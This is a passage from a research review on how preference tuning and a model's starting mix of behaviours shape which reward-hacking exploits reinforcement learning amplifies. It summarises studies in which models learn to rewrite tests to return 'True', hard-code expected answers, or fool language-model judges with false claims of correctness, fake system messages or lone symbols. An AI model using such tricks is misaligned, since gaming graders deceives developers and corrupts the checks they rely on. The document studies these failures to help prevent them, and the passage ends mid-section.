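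Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one trained with this method and the other with ordinary DPO, were each given up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, this method solved 10% more than DPO, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. But DPO did best on easy and medium problems, more varied models were less accurate on a single attempt, and quality fell as α grew.

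*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) adds a similar control to DPO. Raising the entropy coefficient from 1, which is ordinary DPO, to 1.2 increased entropy from 1.32 to 1.72 and the share of distinct word pairs from 63% to 69%. But the benchmark gains came from lowering the coefficient. At 0.95, entropy fell to 1.22 and the score on a coding benchmark rose from 28.8 to 30.7. Developers who choose settings by benchmark score therefore have some reason to prefer a narrower policy.

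Lanchantin and colleagues change the training pairs used in DPO but keep its objective. For each prompt, they sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model. They then use the most unusual high-scoring answer as the preferred example and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. When they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent people, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Their method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and jobs than DPO, with better quality scores. In a story task, variety rose by 74.6% at a similar win rate.

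Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with one whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly, at least among answers that are reasonably likely under the old policy. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.1, the mismatch with the reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, worsened from 5.48 to 6.17, and average length nearly doubled. Entropy fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90, so matching the reward model's preferences more closely did not make the outputs more random.

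None of these methods distinguishes a useful minority answer from an exploit. If each behaviour in the four-way example is treated as a single output, Soft Preference Learning with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2 would give honest solutions 55%, exploit A 1.7% and exploit B 2.4%. Ordinary tuning gave exploit A 0.06% and exploit B 0.12%, so both would be at least 20 times as common when RL began. If the reward model overrates a rare exploit, the selection rule of Lanchantin and colleagues will tend to pick that exploit as the preferred example because it is rare.

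A developer who knows which behaviours to keep can preserve those specifically. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer set how often each of several viewpoints should appear. In theory, the method changes only the balance between viewpoints and leaves the mix of answers within each one the same as under RLHF. In two preliminary tests, it moved the balance closer to the chosen target while the model still learned the rewarded behaviour. To use it against reward hacking, developers would have to list the categories beforehand, but they often don't know an exploit exists until it appears during RL.

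### Rare outputs and absent ones

At the optimum, tuning multiplies each output's old probability by a positive number, so any output that was possible before tuning is still possible afterwards. In this respect tuning is less severe than a founding event, which can remove a variant completely.

In practice the difference can disappear. At β = 0.01, exploit A in the example has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸, so no training run would sample it. At β = 0.1 the probability is about 1 in 1,700, and a run will sample it within a few steps. Whether tuning has removed an exploit therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the policy.

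Several experiments suggest that preference tuning suppresses much more of a model's diversity than it erases. When Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several answers and the probability of each, rather than a single answer, they recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing without further training. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that developers cannot restore lost diversity when the model is used, but they had only tried removing the models' reasoning, which does not change what the prompt asks for.

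Dierking and colleagues pushed suppression further by training models to take one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. After enough training, the models chose that side on nearly all new multiple-choice questions, and telling them to take the other side had almost no effect. They also stopped recognizing which answer expressed the other side. The researchers then briefly trained a Llama model on questions that asked only which answer matched which view. Its ability to take either side when told to rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while its default stayed mostly the same. This quick recovery suggests that the first round of training had not destroyed the ability.

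RL does not supply labelled examples of the behaviour that preference tuning suppressed, and it usually samples from ordinary prompts. If a model produces an exploit only under an unusual prompt, it is very unlikely to produce that exploit under the prompts used in training, even if its parameters still encode everything needed to do so.

Sampling can't prove that an exploit is absent. If an exploit never appears in n independent answers, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers before training, so an exploit they never saw could still have had a probability of up to 1 in 58,000. At that probability, with 256 answers per step, it would appear about once every 230 steps, which is often enough to matter in a long training run.

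## How the starting mixture of behaviours decides what RL amplifies

A starting policy usually has several ways of earning reward, and RL tends to leave it with one. The remaining behaviour could be the one that was most common at the start or the one that earned the most reward. It is hard to tell which explanation is right for most published models, because their developers do not disclose the pretraining data that produced the starting mixture.

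### Frequency against payoff

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models themselves. They mixed general mathematical text with up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable style. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. The researchers then used PPO to train the models on grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any style. The average reward for each style therefore equalled its accuracy.

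The models converged on one style whatever the mixture, often within the first pass through the problems. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in a second style at about the same accuracy.

One model with 150 million parameters began RL with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within one pass, it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. The replicator rule predicts this shift. Under the rule, the ratio between two styles changes at a rate set by the difference in their accuracy, so the more accurate style always overtakes the other, even if it takes longer when it starts out rare.

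The softmax gradient gives frequency more influence. Suppose the rarer style is right 40% of the time and the remaining 10% of answers are always wrong. If the common style is right 35% of the time, the gradient initially raises the rarer style's logit faster. If that figure is 38%, it initially raises the common style's logit faster. Frequency can therefore outweigh a small difference in payoff, at least early in training.

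Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model began RL with a similar mixture of styles, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet it converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, finished less accurate than the first model and got worse near the end of training. Neither equation explains this, because average reward always rises under both. The extra pretraining must have changed something that the starting frequencies and accuracies don't measure, perhaps how easily updates could move the model towards each style. This is only one pair of PPO runs, but with GRPO each model converged on the same style as it had with PPO.

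Model size also changed which style RL amplified. A one-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same data as the first small model, converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and became more accurate than the small one. Another large model, pretrained on all three collections, converged on prose, although prose was its rarest style and was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly in natural language. If so, the outcome depended on how accurate prose could become with training, which its starting accuracy did not show.

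### A few cheating examples in fine-tuning

Payoffs are simpler in Countdown-Code, where a model that rewrites the test always passes. Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the real task.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a stage before RL in which they fine-tuned those six models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally cheated, for example by rewriting the test to return "True". The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or roughly 190, were cheats.

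All six models still almost never cheated when RL began, but during RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. In a final evaluation where the model always chose the most likely next token, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning, but its cheating rate stayed near zero. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and none of the smaller models cheated as persistently as the two larger Qwen models.

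In a control experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats, about 190 examples, from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward rose to about 0.78. The model, grader and RL procedure were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the removed examples.

To check whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats, the researchers built datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained on the higher proportions generally started cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every proportion. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, but both reached 45% to 52% at the higher proportions. The 5% dataset contained 100 cheats, about half as many as the original dataset, so for Llama-3.2-3B the concentration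 of cheats seems to have mattered more than their number.

Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on solutions that were mostly honest but included some cheats may therefore have partly protected the model.

The evidence about which exploit a model learns is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test after being seeded (fine-tuned on data that included cheats), while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct moved the target without seeding. The models also differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues trained them differently, updating all of the 3B model's parameters but using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the 7B model. Without seeding, the 7B model did not learn to cheat, so there is no unseeded 7B exploit to compare. The seeds remain a plausible cause because o4-mini's cheats included rewriting the test. Training seeded 3B models could test this, but the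 published breakdown of exploits covers only the two models above.

Seeding affected more than one exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used another language model to identify cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after RL. The trained models typically cheated by hard-coding the expected answers, a different exploit from the one they had learned in Countdown-Code.

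### Rewards that carry no information

What RL amplifies depends on the starting model as well as the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, so the reward was unrelated to the answer. Under GRPO, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with true rewards. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families usually gained little from random rewards or got worse.

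Part of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. RL with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, a little under half the gain. Shao and colleagues also made the model, before RL, begin every answer by proposing to use Python, which raised its accuracy by 15 points.

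The same instruction lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. That model already used code in 92.2% of its answers and was less accurate when it did. So amplifying a common behaviour improves a model only if that behaviour makes its answers more accurate.

### Three explanations for the gains

Under the covariance rule, a random reward should cause no average change, because it has zero covariance with every property of an answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the observed change to GRPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by that proportion, so clipping limits only its decreases, at 72%. A token at 10% is limited in both directions, at 12% and 8%. Random rewards could therefore favour tokens that are already likely.

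When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. They offered clipping as a hypothesis for the gains in 2025, and they present it as the explanation in the abstract of their 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that clipping is necessary for random rewards to raise accuracy. They repeated the training several times and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the larger part averages to zero, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The effect of a consistent push grows in direct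 proportion to the number of steps, so a push 17 times smaller could catch up after about 300 steps. The gains without clipping are therefore better evidence than this calculation that clipping isn't necessary.

Another explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen models had probably seen benchmark problems during pretraining, so RL could bring out answers they had memorized. It reproduced the gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues' results partly support the contamination explanation. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training cutoff, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

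*Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that the usual test format probably underestimates the base model's starting accuracy. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model adapting to the format.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule out contamination by showing that random rewards also improved a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. But they acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

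*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using synthetic arithmetic problems and saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with openly documented training. One checkpoint began with 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Leaked benchmark answers can't easily explain this gain. But the average change varied erratically across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

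Chen and colleagues propose model strength as the explanation. They calculate that when n of a group's G answers are correct, random rewards reduce the advantage that correct answers should receive by an average of n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss equals the entire signal that true rewards would have provided, so a small loss means only that there was little to learn. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

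Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of answer quality separately from the effect of the model that learns from the answers. They saved answers from two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Answers from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
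|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the proportion of correct answers in the data can't be the whole explanation. It started at only 13.5% accuracy, so a model can benefit without being right most of the time. Even when rewards are informative, accuracy before training can be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Two other OLMo checkpoints began at 3.5%, but with true rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

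The prompt also affects the result. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can help on a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts but raise entropy and damage performance on a broad set of 10,000 prompts. The number of prompts, as well as their breadth, may have contributed to this difference.

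Clipping may contribute to the gains in some settings, and contamination probably inflates them on MATH-500, but the gains can occur without either. The starting model clearly matters, though researchers have not identified which of its properties predict how it responds to RL.

### How far this resembles genetic drift

Random rewards resemble genetic drift in that behaviours change in frequency even though none has an advantage. In drift, a neutral variant's average frequency across many populations stays the same, and its chance of eventually taking over equals its starting frequency. If code reasoning drifted this way from a starting frequency of 65%, it would eventually take over in about 65% of runs and disappear from the rest.

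The runs without clipping, in which performance rose or fell by chance, look somewhat like drift. Chen and colleagues' runs on harder competition problems do too, since the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little improvement.

With clipping, the changes look more consistent in direction. Shao and colleagues tried four nonzero probabilities of reward, from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points each time. This is only suggestive, because a behaviour that starts at 65% of outputs would take over all four times by drift alone about 18% of the time.

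The comparison with drift also fails for entropy. Drift reduces variation on average until one variant remains. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized policy with two behaviours and no clipping, small random updates reduce entropy on average only while the more common behaviour has a probability below about 82%. Above that level, the updates increase entropy on average, which works against either behaviour taking over completely. In their experiments, entropy rose without clipping and fell with clipping.

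### The starting mixture when payoffs are equal

A founder effect, in the strict sense, occurs when two policies face the same rewards but end up different because they started with different mixtures of behaviours. *Echo Chamber* does not show this, because the styles differed in accuracy and the winning style changed while the starting mixture stayed nearly the same. The Countdown-Code control does show a founder effect in whether an exploit takes over, because rewriting the test earned the same reward in both runs.

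The equations predict that a modest difference in starting frequency can decide which of two equally rewarded exploits dominates. Suppose exploits A and B always pass, everything else fails, and A starts at 2% of outputs and B at 1%. Under the replicator rule, A stays twice as common as B. Under the softmax gradient, with a separate logit for each behaviour, A is six times as common as B by the time the two exploits make up half of all outputs, and 16 times as common when they make up 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not these ratios.

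The seeded 7B model was even more one-sided. When Khalifa and colleagues sampled its answers at random, it rewrote the test in 99.96% of its cheats. This fits the prediction, but they did not measure how common each exploit was before RL. Moving the target may also have passed less reliably, because the model still had to write a matching expression.

Clay and colleagues changed the starting frequency of a rewarded behaviour, producing an exact film quotation, by fine-tuning some copies of their models to make it more likely and others to make it nearly impossible. During RL, the first group learned it quickly and the second never did. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed. Those two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the fine-tuned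 copies give stronger evidence. Because the experiment rewarded only one behaviour, it can't show which of several exploits RL would amplify.

Most graders accept some exploits more often than others, so which exploits RL amplifies usually depends on both their starting frequency and their payoff. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automated graders, describes controlled arithmetic experiments in which the damage from an exploit depended on its starting frequency multiplied by its reward advantage.

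## Which exploit is found first

A grader may accept several exploits, and the starting policy may occasionally produce each of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether two measurements made before training can predict which exploit a policy will learn first. Their policy answered mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a language model judge that compared its answer with the correct one. Some judges also accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a punctuation mark or a claim that the answer is correct.

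The prediction uses each exploit's exposure, which is the average number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start of RL. Exposure equals answers per step × propensity × acceptance rate. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 4% of answers and passes 63% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5. If it made up 0.3% of answers and passed at the same rate, its exposure would be about 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasoned that if every exploit takes off after earning roughly the same number of rewards, the one with the highest exposure should take off first.

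### What the judges accept

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of worthless answer. Thirteen came from earlier work on mathematical judges by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The patterns include random characters, text made to look like a system message, and explanations that include a claim of correctness but no work. For each pattern, Lyu's team submitted a typical example to seven judges as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

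The smallest judge, which gives a verdict without reasoning first, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The largest, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in 2026, accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems and each of the others on at most 3.2%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reveal these weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed, which raised the share it recognized from 49% to 62%. But during RL, a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge but not the original. When Lyu and colleagues tested both judges, the fine-tuned one was again more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet it accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

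### Seeding the exploits

The policy, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns on its own. Their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had always accepted them. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns.

They randomly split the patterns into three groups and made three starting policies, rotating the doses so that each group received each dose once (a Latin square). The table shows the share of fine-tuning examples that each pattern replaced.

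| Starting policy | Group A (5 patterns) | Group B (5 patterns) | Group C (4 patterns) | All patterns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% each | 1.2% each | 4.0% each | 23.5% |
| 2 | 1.2% each | 4.0% each | 0.3% each | 27.2% |
| 3 | 4.0% each | 0.3% each | 1.2% each | 26.3% |

The rotation separates propensity from acceptance, which might otherwise be correlated if judges tend to accept formats that policies favour. A given judge accepts a pattern at the same rate across the three policies, while the pattern's propensity changes greatly. The researchers measured the actual propensities by sampling and recorded every exposure before RL began.

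They then carried out 36 main GRPO runs. The 24 core runs combined four judges, the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more runs tested three other judges on the hard problems, and three control runs used a policy whose fine-tuning contained no worthless answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step.

Every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers and measured the share that were wrong, followed a given pattern, and fooled the judge. They defined a pattern's onset as the first of two consecutive tests in which its share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

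### Exposure and the first exploit

At least one pattern reached onset in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure reached onset first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in 6 of them, and the pattern with the highest propensity was first in 2. In 5 of the 12, the first pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

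No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. That threshold came from the core runs, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of the 9 runs with other judges. It also fits the results for the two related judges that Huang and colleagues compared. On hard problems, all three starting policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge. Only one learned to exploit the original judge, and it was the only policy with an exposure above 1.92 for that judge.

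Acceptance rates alone are more useful for ruling patterns out than for choosing among the rest. If we pick at random one pattern that reached onset in the core runs and one that did not, ranking them by exposure puts the one that reached onset higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate and 84.7% for propensity. Acceptance rate probably does well here because there are many patterns that judges never accept.

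Across the 12 winners, the onset step was also roughly proportional to 1/exposure, as the simplified equations predict for small groups. Each winner had received between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset, which loosely supports the idea that onset follows a fixed number of rewards.

Every winner would still have ranked first if log propensity had anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of log acceptance, so these results are not enough to conclude that propensity and acceptance matter equally. The 12 runs are also not fully independent, because they share three starting policies.

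### What the seeding leaves untested

None of the three unseeded control runs showed exploitation in 300 steps, whereas all three matching seeded runs did. In the core runs, none of the 112 run-pattern combinations at the 0.3% dose reached onset, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The test had little power, because all the core onsets came from only four patterns, and the smallest p-value it could have produced was 0.017.

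The controls do not show that an unseeded policy is safe. If exposure stayed at 0.03, earning even 234 rewards would take about 8,000 steps. Unseeded models can also learn to exploit other graders, as a 3-billion-parameter model did in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues.

Seeding raises a policy's propensity to produce chosen exploits. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is evidence about propensity rather than entropy or variety of meaning, because it did not compare a policy with generally varied outputs to one with repetitive outputs. Preference tuning would affect which exploit is found first in the same way only if it changed the policy's relative propensities to produce exploits that the judge accepts.

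### Setting exposure against a single factor

In the main runs, the worthless examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, much more than a developer would likely include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more starting policies, each seeded with only two patterns that together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, the pattern with the higher propensity had the lower acceptance rate. They tested three pairs, each in two runs on hard problems. The table shows one run for each pair.

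| Pair of patterns | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| | | | | |
| Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Opening phrase with no answer | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| | | | | |
| Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

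The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, as the researchers had predicted before training. Predictions based on acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the two runs with the last pair. These runs are better evidence than the dose test that both factors matter. Across the two experiments, exposure correctly predicted which pattern came first in every run with exploitation for all nine starting policies. Propensity did so for four of the nine, and acceptance rate for two.

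All six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but within the predicted ranges. As the winning patterns spread, their reward rate rose to two to three times its starting value.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four core runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering an exploit. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the pattern that had taken over in the original run did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps because another pattern took over instead.

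Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern stayed rare and the pattern ranked third by exposure won. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so the policy gained little by producing it.

### Why exploits took off only on hard problems

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for easy problems. Among the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, 7 showed exploitation only on the hard problems and none showed it only on the easy ones. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare on easy problems, although the judges accepted worthless answers equally often on both sets.

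The likely reason is that GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer of the answers in its group pass. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times the 0.7 to 0.8 it had on easy ones.

Most of this difference comes from subtracting the group's average reward. At pass rates of 21% and 64%, a passing response's reward exceeds the average by 0.79 and 0.36, a ratio of 2.2. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that ratio by only about 1.2. Bay and Yearick show that this division gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

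The judge also rejects some exploits, and these rejections lower the policy's tendency to produce them. For large groups, *SPPO* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) for a pass and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure. If the judge accepts an exploit a fraction a of the time, its average advantage is therefore

(a − q)/√(q(1 − q))

So an exploit gains only if it passes more often than the policy's average answer. The table applies this formula to three acceptance rates.

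| Exploit's acceptance rate | Average advantage on hard problems (q = 21%) | Average advantage on easy problems (q = 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.22 | −0.71 |
| 61% | +0.98 | −0.06 |
| 90% | +1.69 | +0.54 |

An exploit with a 61% acceptance rate would grow quickly on hard problems and slowly decline on easy ones, where honest attempts pass slightly more often. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, and the resulting score also ranked all the main-run winners first. In the core runs, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mostly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems. The score also explains why the predicted pattern stayed rare in the fourth blocked run, though it still ranked another pattern above the one that won.

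The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, so they may also differ in other relevant ways. But the gap in advantage remained among problems from a single source. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead varied the difficulty of the exploit. It hid the answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, either stated plainly or as the result of a short calculation. A model learned to use the plainly stated answer within a few steps, but took longer to learn to use the one it had to calculate. This fits the idea that an exploit spreads faster when it is easier than the real task.

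### How another exploit takes over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. A second pattern also reached onset in two main runs and in one of the runs with a blocked pattern. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one.

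The formula for average advantage explains why. Suppose the false claim of authority, which passes 61% of the time, comes to fill nearly every group. The group's pass rate rises to about 61%, so the false claim's average advantage falls to about zero. The empty explanation, which passes 90% of the time, still has an average advantage of +0.59. An exploit that passes 30% of the time now has an average advantage of −0.64, although its advantage was slightly positive at the start. If honest attempts still passed only 21% of the time, their average advantage would be −0.82, so the policy would also be learning to stop making them.

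An exploit can replace another only if it keeps appearing in the policy's answers. In one run with this pair, the false claim of authority took over first, and the empty explanation replaced it 20 steps later. In the other run, the empty explanation disappeared from the answers and the false claim kept its lead. The explanation started at 0.39% of answers in the first run and 0.59% in the second, so a higher starting propensity did not ensure its survival. Chance probably played a part, as it does when a fitter bacterial lineage dies out before it can benefit from clonal interference.

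The mix of exploits in the starting policy therefore affects both which exploit earns rewards first and whether a more reliable one is later available to replace it. If preference tuning removed the empty explanation but left the false claim of authority, the false claim would still be the first exploit, but the policy might never progress to the empty explanation, which fools the judge more often.

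### Exploits that work on only some problems

An average acceptance rate doesn't show whether an exploit works on every problem or only on some. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this difference in *Wrong the Same Way*, using 64 multiplication problems and a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. Their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, which left the checker's total number of errors unchanged.

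Before RL, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. With GRPO, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on every problem. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rejecting an answer on one problem also makes it less likely on others. In a version of the experiment without sampling noise, the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model.

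Their theory gives a condition similar to Lyu and colleagues'. A wrong answer tends to gain on the correct one when a large enough share of its probability falls on problems that accept it, and that share must exceed the policy's overall pass rate. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can spread early and decline later. The condition covers only part of the effect, and whether wrong answers increased or decreased overall also depended on the learning rate.

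This matters when a developer can fix only some of a grader's errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Stopping the grader from accepting a wrong answer that worked on every problem left the model's final accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing scattered errors did, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The same logic suggests that an exploit that works on every task, such as rewriting a test, has an advantage over one that works on a single task because of a developer's mistake.

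### Evidence from other kinds of grader

Exposure applies to exploits that are worthless answers that sometimes pass, but an exploit can also be a feature added to good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset. The researchers suggest that the rewarded features were too rare in the other two, but they did not test this by making those features more common.

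Among the six, features that more often accompanied good answers early in training tended to surge sooner. This fits the covariance rule, since rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them. Considering only exposure to the bias would miss this effect.

Frequency alone was also misleading in a coding environment described in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). The model could see example tests and earned full reward for passing them. Among programs that passed only these tests, ordinary mistakes were at first more common than hard-coded answers, yet hard-coding came to dominate. This may be because hard-coding passes the visible tests reliably, while ordinary mistakes pass only by luck and have little in common that training could reinforce. Deng and colleagues also found that, across training setups, the starting rate of cheating did not by itself determine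 when cheating took hold.

Someone can correctly predict which exploit a model will find first and still not know how much harm the exploit will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing correct arithmetic and opened with the word, though their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and invent its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

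Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few of the model's wrong answers. Their measure counts errors in the model's own answers, so it already combines propensity with acceptance, much as exposure does.

### Do repeated runs find the same exploits?

Lyu and colleagues ran each of their three pairs of patterns twice, with different random seeds and slightly different fine-tuning data. In every pair, the same pattern appeared first both times. The runs were less consistent after that. In the pair with an opening phrase and a lone symbol, the phrase overtook the symbol in both runs, but it appeared 10 steps after the symbol in one and 130 steps after it in the other.

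In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) repeated training many more times. At the games company Electronic Arts, they used RL to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agent controlled a forward and earned rewards for scoring, with smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the goal and taking promising shots.

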